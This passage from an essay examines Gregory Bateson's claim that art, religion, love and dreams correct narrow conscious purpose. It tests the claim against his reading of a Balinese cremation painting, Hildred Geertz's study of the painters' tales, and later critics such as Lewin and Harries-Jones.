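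He also tried a sexual reading, with the tower as a phallus about to pass through a narrow entrance, and remarked that anyone can play this game. Bateson thought the picture would be trivial if it were only about sex or only about social organisation. He found it profound because it was about both, and about cremation too, and so was really about relationship. He took it as affirming that it is a "vulgar error" to aim at turbulence alone or at serenity alone, because each depends on the other. He wrote that conceiving and making the picture must have given the painter an experience that exposed this error.

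*B148 Cremation*, a record in the online Virtual Museum of Balinese Painting, confirms the contrast itself. It describes what appears to be the same picture, with a turbulent group of men at the bottom, women carrying offerings above, and the tower linking the two spaces. The record is not wholly independent of Bateson, because the historian Adrian Vickers helped to build the museum, and his *Visual methods and the study of Balinese art collections* (2020) draws on methods from Bateson's writings.

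Bateson's moral is much less secure. The procession is moving out of the crowd, through a gate and into the calm courtyard. A viewer could just as well conclude that ritual leads people from turmoil to calm, and that calm is the better state. Bateson gives no reason to prefer his reading. His account of primary process makes the difficulty worse, because a code without negatives cannot directly convey that neither turbulence nor serenity can be chosen alone. Bateson added that claim himself to a painting that places the two side by side.

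Bateson also put into a sentence the kind of message that, by his own account, words would falsify. A defender can answer that a critic who describes a dance isn't offering the description as a substitute. On this view, the sentence leaves out the evidence, which only the skill provides, that the artist also knew the thing unconsciously. This is a fair reply, but it means that any correction has to come from making or viewing the picture, and Bateson has no evidence about either. He quotes neither the painter nor anybody who saw the work. Jatasura's later life doesn't supply that evidence. He joined the guerrillas fighting the Dutch after the Second World War, but a man can learn from painting that turbulence and serenity belong together and still take up arms against a colonial government. He died in 1948 after a severe beating. *Ida Bagus Made Jatasura*, his entry in the same online museum,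 records a dispute over whether the Dutch had captured him or he had reported to them voluntarily.

Even if one painter learned this, that wouldn't show that art in general makes people wiser. The Trafalgar Square lions are skilful work, and by Bateson's account they carry a message about empire. He could say that such art fails to achieve integration, as he said that much advertising starts from an abstract idea and merely decorates it. But if only art that corrects people counts as successful, then the claim that successful art corrects people is true by definition. The novelist Tim Parks accepts that the Balinese picture is about connectedness, and hopes that fiction might make readers a little less eager to intervene in things. Yet in *Art and Eschatology* he says that Bateson probably didn't believe that looking at pictures would make humanity less destructive. If so, much of the 1967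 argument is lost, because Bateson had named art first among the things that keep purposive reason from destroying life.

### Hildred Geertz and the painters' stories

Bateson could have drawn on the painters' own words. He and Mead had collected more than 1,200 Balinese paintings, about 800 of them from Batuan, and had asked each painter to tell the story behind his picture. Their assistant Kaler typed the tales in Balinese. Picard (2018), in a review of Hildred Geertz's *Storytelling in Bali*, recounts how Mead showed the paintings in 1973 to Geertz, an anthropologist who did fieldwork in Batuan between 1981 and 1988. The book contains 137 of the tales in English, each with its painting. Bateson used none of this material in his paper because he thought that turning a picture into mythology and then analysing the mythology avoided the question of what art is. Leaving out the stories was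 reasonable for studying style, but it excluded the best evidence of what the painters thought they were doing.

Geertz interprets the pictures through the beliefs of the people who made them. Two chapters of *Images of Power* (Geertz 1994) are titled "The Everyday World of (Mere) Appearances" and "The Real World of Dangerous Powers". According to Picard's summary of her later book, the painters lived among countless spirits that could harm or help people through human intermediaries. They feared sorcery by fellow villagers and the anger of gods, demons and ancestors. Healers and priests had a power called *sakti*, which could both create and destroy. Geertz finds strong ambivalence in the tales about the magic of kings, priests and sorcerers, along with strains within families and villages.

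Geertz sees beings and powers that the villagers believed in and had to deal with, where Bateson saw passion beneath etiquette. Bateson treated the subject of a picture as almost incidental, but Geertz thinks the painters' subjects show what worried them. The two readings overlap. In SAPIENS's *The Vibrant Worlds of Batuan Paintings in Bali*, Annie Tucker and the anthropologist Robert Lemelson write that Batuan artists were particularly interested in invisible powers that disturb human activity, and in people's attempts to keep harmony through ritual. A cremation with turmoil below and women bringing offerings above fits this description at least as well as it fits Bateson's. But on this reading ritual holds the turmoil in check, so the two are not equal.

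The study of the collection raises a further problem for Bateson's method. Batuan painters made these pictures for Westerners and followed Western pictorial conventions. Two European artists living in Bali, Walter Spies and Rudolf Bonnet, had encouraged the new style. Geertz, whom Picard quotes, compares the pictures to "briefly overheard fragments from ongoing conversations between the Balinese and the foreigners". Bateson and Mead were major customers. They paid well and, according to SAPIENS, invited artists to draw on dreams and fantasies, which were unusual subjects for Balinese painting. Geertz concluded that the anthropologists had no significant influence on which tales the painters told. But Bateson had set the tales aside and relied on the style, which the painters had developed partly for foreign buyers. That makes it harder to treat the style as information about Balinese culture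 alone.

Geertz's work can't settle what Jatasura meant by his cremation scene either. She began her fieldwork more than forty years after he painted it, and her main informant was another Batuan painter, Ida Bagus Madé Togog. Bateson and Mead had been in a better position to ask, since they filmed Jatasura at work and collected nearly every picture he made while they were in Bali. But Jatasura had been dead for almost twenty years when Bateson wrote his paper.

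## Religion, dreams and beauty in the later work, and how the claim has fared since

Art is the main remedy in Bateson's 1967 conference paper. Elsewhere he treated it as one of several, and his list kept changing. In his London lecture of the same year, he listed dreams, poetry, making or looking at art, and "the best of religion" as activities in which the whole person takes part.

Bateson was less sure about LSD and similar drugs. He thought people were taking them to make up for an excess of purpose, but doubted that they would find wisdom that way. In his view, someone who simply relaxes conscious control and lets unconscious material out has exchanged one partial view of the self for another. Trying LSD left him thinking that "pure dream was, like pure purpose, rather trivial". He wanted a synthesis of the two views, which he admitted was harder. He had just recommended dreams as a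 corrective, but if pure dream is trivial, dreams can correct people only when something connects them to waking thought, and he didn't say what that would be.

By 1968 Bateson had dropped dreams from the list and put love first. He borrowed the philosopher Martin Buber's distinction between "I-Thou" and "I-It" relations. I-It relations are how people normally deal with objects, and with each other when purpose matters more to them than love. Bateson thought an I-Thou relation with a society or an ecosystem was conceivable, because its circuits make it somewhat like a living thing. After love he listed the arts and humanities, then contact with animals and the natural world, which he said breeds wisdom "perhaps—sometimes". He also listed religion, but said only "There is religion."

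Love can stop someone from treating a person or a forest as a mere means, but it doesn't reveal how the circuits work. A father who loves his sick child but has never heard of antibiotic resistance will still press the doctor for antibiotics.

### Beauty as the recognition of mind

In his January 1970 lecture "Form, Substance, and Difference", Bateson widened the meaning of "mind". When a man fells a tree, differences in the cut face reach his eye, pass through his brain and muscles to the axe, and produce a new cut face, which he sees before the next stroke. Bateson counted this whole loop of man, axe and tree as a mental system, and he counted an ecosystem as one too. He thought each person's mind was part of a larger mind, and that this larger mind was perhaps what some people meant by God.

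Bateson explained beauty with an example from Wordsworth, who wrote of a man to whom a primrose by the river was a yellow primrose and nothing more. Bateson said the flower is beautiful because we are aware that only information processing, which he equated with thought, could have put its features together. In his view, when we find the flower beautiful, we recognise another mind in the world outside us.

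Flowers suit this account well. Harries-Jones, in *Gregory Bateson and Ecological Aesthetics*, notes that honeybees favour the radial symmetry of daisies and sunflowers, while bumblebees prefer the two-sided symmetry of orchids and foxgloves. What insects notice therefore partly shapes a flower's form, and people respond to some of the same patterns. But snowflakes are beautiful too, and they form when water vapour freezes, without trial and error or any circuit that corrects mistakes. If Bateson replied that people wrongly sense a mind behind a snowflake, he would have to accept that the feeling of beauty is not a reliable sign of one.

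Bateson wrote in the lecture that recognising mind in the world makes people aware of "beauty" or "ugliness". He also didn't explain what decides between them, which anyone hoping to use beauty as a guide would need to know. *Beautiful Minds* (Lowney, 2021), a sympathetic account, proposes health as the answer. A male bird of paradise displays his condition in the symmetry of his feathers and in his dance. Drawing on Noel Charlton's study of Bateson, Lowney suggests that people likewise find a well-integrated organism or habitat beautiful and a sick one ugly.

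The bird's case is plausible because females that judged mates poorly would leave fewer healthy young. Evolution may also have given people some ability to recognize good country by eye, but that ability is easy to fool. Growers carried the water hyacinth from South America to other continents for its flowers, and it has choked lakes and rivers there.

Bateson did not offer beauty as a substitute for thinking. In the 1970 lecture he complained about psychologists who tried to "humanize" their science by preaching against the intellect, which he said made as much sense as trying to improve physics by throwing away the mathematics. He held that feelings accompany computations about relationships such as love, hate and dependency, and he saw no objection to calling these computations thought. Artists and poets, he said, are concerned with bridges between this kind of thought and thought about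 separate things. An artist's skill combines conscious, unconscious and external levels of mind, and the work is a statement about how these levels combine.

He also viewed LSD more favorably than he had in 1967. On the drug, he had stopped feeling any division between himself and the music he was listening to, and he called this state "surely more correct" than the usual one. His theory supports this, since it treats the music as he perceived it as part of his mind. But a listener can lose the sense of a boundary without learning anything about how the circuit works.

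Bateson admitted that he couldn't think in the new way himself. He could explain it, but when he cut down a tree he still thought that "Gregory Bateson" was cutting down the tree. He advised his audience to trust no policy decisions from people who lacked the habit of thinking this way, which would have ruled out his own. He credited Johann Sebastian Bach and the poet William Blake with the right understanding.

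### The crab and the pattern which connects

In the 1950s Bateson taught a class of art students in San Francisco who distrusted science. He put a cooked crab on the table and asked them to imagine they were Martians who had never seen one, and to say how they could tell it had once been alive. They noticed that it was symmetrical, and then that one claw was bigger than the other. Somebody said that both claws were made of the same parts. This delighted Bateson, because the speaker had set size aside and attended to relations. The crab's legs followed the same plan, and a similar correspondence links the human arm and leg.

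Bateson (1979), in *Mind and Nature*, used this story to define "aesthetic" as "responsive to the pattern which connects". The definition leaves out pleasure and taste, and it applies to anatomists as well as painters. It also makes his claim about art easier to believe, because someone who wants to eat the crab has no reason to compare its claws with its legs, and a habit of looking for such relations might carry over to other things.

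An eye for form may not carry over to causal circuits. A crab's claws and legs are visible together, but in the beer game most of the loop is out of sight or weeks away. A player could have an excellent eye for form and still forget the beer already on order. Bateson never compared people trained in an art with people who weren't, so he had no evidence either way.

Bateson did not think he had finished the theory. *Mind and Nature*, which came twelve years after the conference paper, ends with an imaginary conversation in which a father says that the reply to crude materialism is beauty, or ugliness, not miracles. His daughter tells him that this is the book he should have written. He answers that he had to write the present one first, and calls consciousness and aesthetics "the great untouched questions".

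### Things better left unsaid

Bateson planned another book on those questions but died in 1980. His daughter, the anthropologist Mary Catherine Bateson, completed it as *Angels Fear* (1987). Much of the book concerns what it calls noncommunication. It argues that living systems depend on some information not reaching some of their parts, and that certain ideas and acts change for the worse when people become conscious of them or talk about them.

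Bateson had already found an example in Coleridge's *Rime of the Ancient Mariner*. The mariner has killed an albatross and has to wear it around his neck. It falls off when he blesses the sea snakes "unaware". Blessing them in order to get rid of the bird would presumably not have worked.

*Angels Fear* recounts a case involving the Native American Church, which was under legal attack because its members use the cactus peyote in worship. The anthropologist Sol Tax suggested filming a ceremony to show outsiders that it was serious religion. The members refused, although the film might have protected them. Bateson admired the refusal because he thought it would have been absurd for them to give up their integrity to save a religion that existed to cultivate that integrity.

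Another of Bateson's examples was his own attempt to play the violin. He kept correcting himself as he played, and the corrections spoiled the whole. The family therapist Wendel Ray recalled this in *Continuing the Conversation*, the American Society of Cybernetics' newsletter. In 1987 the newsletter gave much of two issues to the book.

Self-conscious correction can ruin a performance, though it is useful in a lesson. A camera would have brought an audience into a private act of prayer. Neither case shows that understanding something damages it. The communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, reviewing the book in the newsletter, contrasted Bateson with the psychologist Carl Jung. Jung feared that people would fail to come to grips with their unconscious, while Bateson feared that if they tampered with a certain core of it, they might destroy the fabric of society.

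That fear has political consequences, because if a society must leave some of its premises unexamined, whoever benefits from those premises also escapes examination. Bali's rigid castes would likely have been protected in this way. According to Lowney, Bateson accepted that his view led to a certain conservatism. Lowney adds that not every traditional practice is ecologically wise.

### Taking up art on purpose

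Suppose a woman reads Bateson, decides that she is too purposive, and takes up painting to become wiser. She has done exactly what he warned against, because she is using painting as a means to an end, as one more technique in the bag of tricks.

In *Mind and Nature*, Bateson said he did not believe that people first danced for rain in order to make it rain. He suspected that the dance had affirmed their membership in the larger system of life, and that rainmaking was a degenerate version of the ritual. He thought that magic, like applied science, always offers the possibility of control.

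Three therapists, Douglas Flemons, Jerry Gale and Ray, discussed the problem in the American Society of Cybernetics newsletter. Ray quoted a line from *Angels Fear*, "We cannot construct something and designate it as sacred." Flemons took it as a warning against founding a Batesonian religion, since a deliberately created religion would not be sacred. He also thought that purpose gets in the way of helping families, so he faced the same difficulty in his own work.

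In the same issue, James McNeley described a religion that doesn't fit this rule. He wrote that Navajo people seek to live in balance with the powers in the natural world, and that when they lose this balance they use ritual to correct errors and restore it. Such ritual has a purpose, and it is sacred to the people who perform it. McNeley was defending Bateson, and thought that Navajo religion and Bateson's science help people think about the world in much the same way. But his example suggests that Bateson, who gave no evidence of what the first rain dancers intended, was too quick to treat a practical aim as a sign of decay.

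Bateson had an answer to the difficulty, at least for art. In the 1967 lecture he allowed that an artist may consciously intend to sell a picture, and even to make it. But while making it, the artist has to relax conscious control, and the conscious mind plays only a small part.

*Mind and Nature* contains the material for a better answer, although Bateson did not use it for this. He took from the biologist Horst Mittelstaedt a distinction between two ways of improving an action, feedback and calibration. A man with a rifle uses feedback when he looks along the sights, sees his error and corrects it before he fires. A man shooting at a flying bird with a shotgun has no time for that, because aiming and firing are one act. He can improve only through calibration, which means practising on many targets until his nerves and muscles have changed.

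Practice with a shotgun changes the shooter, whereas a rifleman can hit the target without changing himself. Bateson also gave the example of a man who sets his thermostat by what feels comfortable. The man decides that he is getting soft and deliberately takes up outdoor training, which changes his idea of comfort and therefore the setting he wants.

Painting could work in the same way. The woman chooses to practise, and practice changes what she notices and perhaps what she wants, including the aim she started with. Similarly, people go to bed on purpose but can't fall asleep by trying. This answers the objection that the remedy defeats itself, but it does not show that practice makes anyone wiser, because calibration can go in any direction. Bateson's list of other things that might change a man's tolerance for cold included becoming a monk or a soldier.

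### War and "the best of religion"

In *Angels Fear Revisited*, Mary Catherine Bateson (2014) wrote of a renewal of apparently religious warfare "all over the planet" and a resurgence of fundamentalism among Muslims, Christians, Jews and Hindus, and in patches among Buddhists. She compared this kind of faith to that of a student of hers who took religious texts as literally true.

Her father's theory helps to explain the literalism. If religion uses the code of dreams, which has no way to mark a metaphor as a metaphor, some believers will read a sacred story as fact or as an order. But then the danger comes from the same code that was supposed to heal.

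Bateson knew that art has a similar record. In 1943 he wrote a long analysis of *Hitlerjunge Quex*, a Nazi feature film about a boy who dies for the Hitler Youth. In *Mind and Nature* he remarked on a constant tendency to vulgarise religion by turning it into entertainment, politics, magic or "power".

Bateson conceded a good deal with the words "the best of", and the concession looks larger when read with his other work. At the end of the 1968 paper he used the biblical Job as an example of narrow piety, which he listed alongside Job's purposiveness and worldly success. In 1970 he went further and blamed a common religious belief for the damage he wanted to repair. People who put God outside the creation and think that God made them in his image, he argued, will see themselves as outside it too, and will take the world around them to be mindless and theirs to exploit. If they also have advanced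 technology, he said, their chance of survival is that of "a snowball in hell".

Somebody therefore has to sort the best of religion from the rest. Bateson's test was whether a religion helps people to see themselves as parts of a larger system. He defended that test with arguments from cybernetics, so conscious reasoning has to correct religion before religion can correct conscious reasoning. This circle needn't be vicious, and Bateson came close to accepting it in a 1978 memorandum to his fellow regents of the University of California. He wrote that "rigor alone is paralytic death, but imagination alone is insanity," which is much more even-handed than his claim of 1967.

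### Lewin and Harries-Jones

Philip Lewin, who taught at Clarkson University in New York State, reviewed *Angels Fear* for the American Society of Cybernetics newsletter. He admired its account of how living things know the world, and compared it to the work of the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. But the book closes with the hope that systemic thinking will spread and make people more responsible towards living things, which Lewin called "puerile, surprisingly naive". He was astonished that an anthropologist concerned with systems had left out any serious history or economics.

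Lewin's complaint applies to most of the remedies. Love, art and religion affect individuals, but much of the pressure towards narrow purposes comes from rules and markets. Mr Smith has the same duties in the boardroom on Monday even if he spends his weekends listening to Bach and looking at primroses.

The anthropologist Peter Harries-Jones reads Bateson more favourably. In his later essay he argues that Bateson's aesthetics was participatory and concerned how people perceive changes in the habitat they live in, unlike the usual Western art appreciation, which centres on individual taste. On this view, Western science broke nature into bits for short-term industrial and military ends, and it has refused to join aesthetics to its own work, which is the only way it might restore a sense of the whole. Harries-Jones adds that Bateson wanted ecologists and anthropologists to enter into other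 cultures' spiritual practices to understand how each culture sees the rhythms of life and death, but did not want people to adopt those practices.

Harries-Jones takes one example from Katja Neves-Graça's fieldwork in the Azores. Daniel, a former whaler, takes tourists out to see whales. In the old hunt, a whaler had to consider everything the animal might do next, and in that sense become a whale himself. Daniel wants his passengers to glimpse the beauty he saw then. Harries-Jones says this aim makes Daniel's trips markedly different from other operators'.

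This is the kind of beauty Bateson had in mind, a pattern perceived from inside a relationship. Daniel perceived it while killing whales, and it did not by itself end the hunt. He turned to tourism after whaling was prohibited in the islands, and what he had learned as a hunter shaped how he showed the animals to other people.
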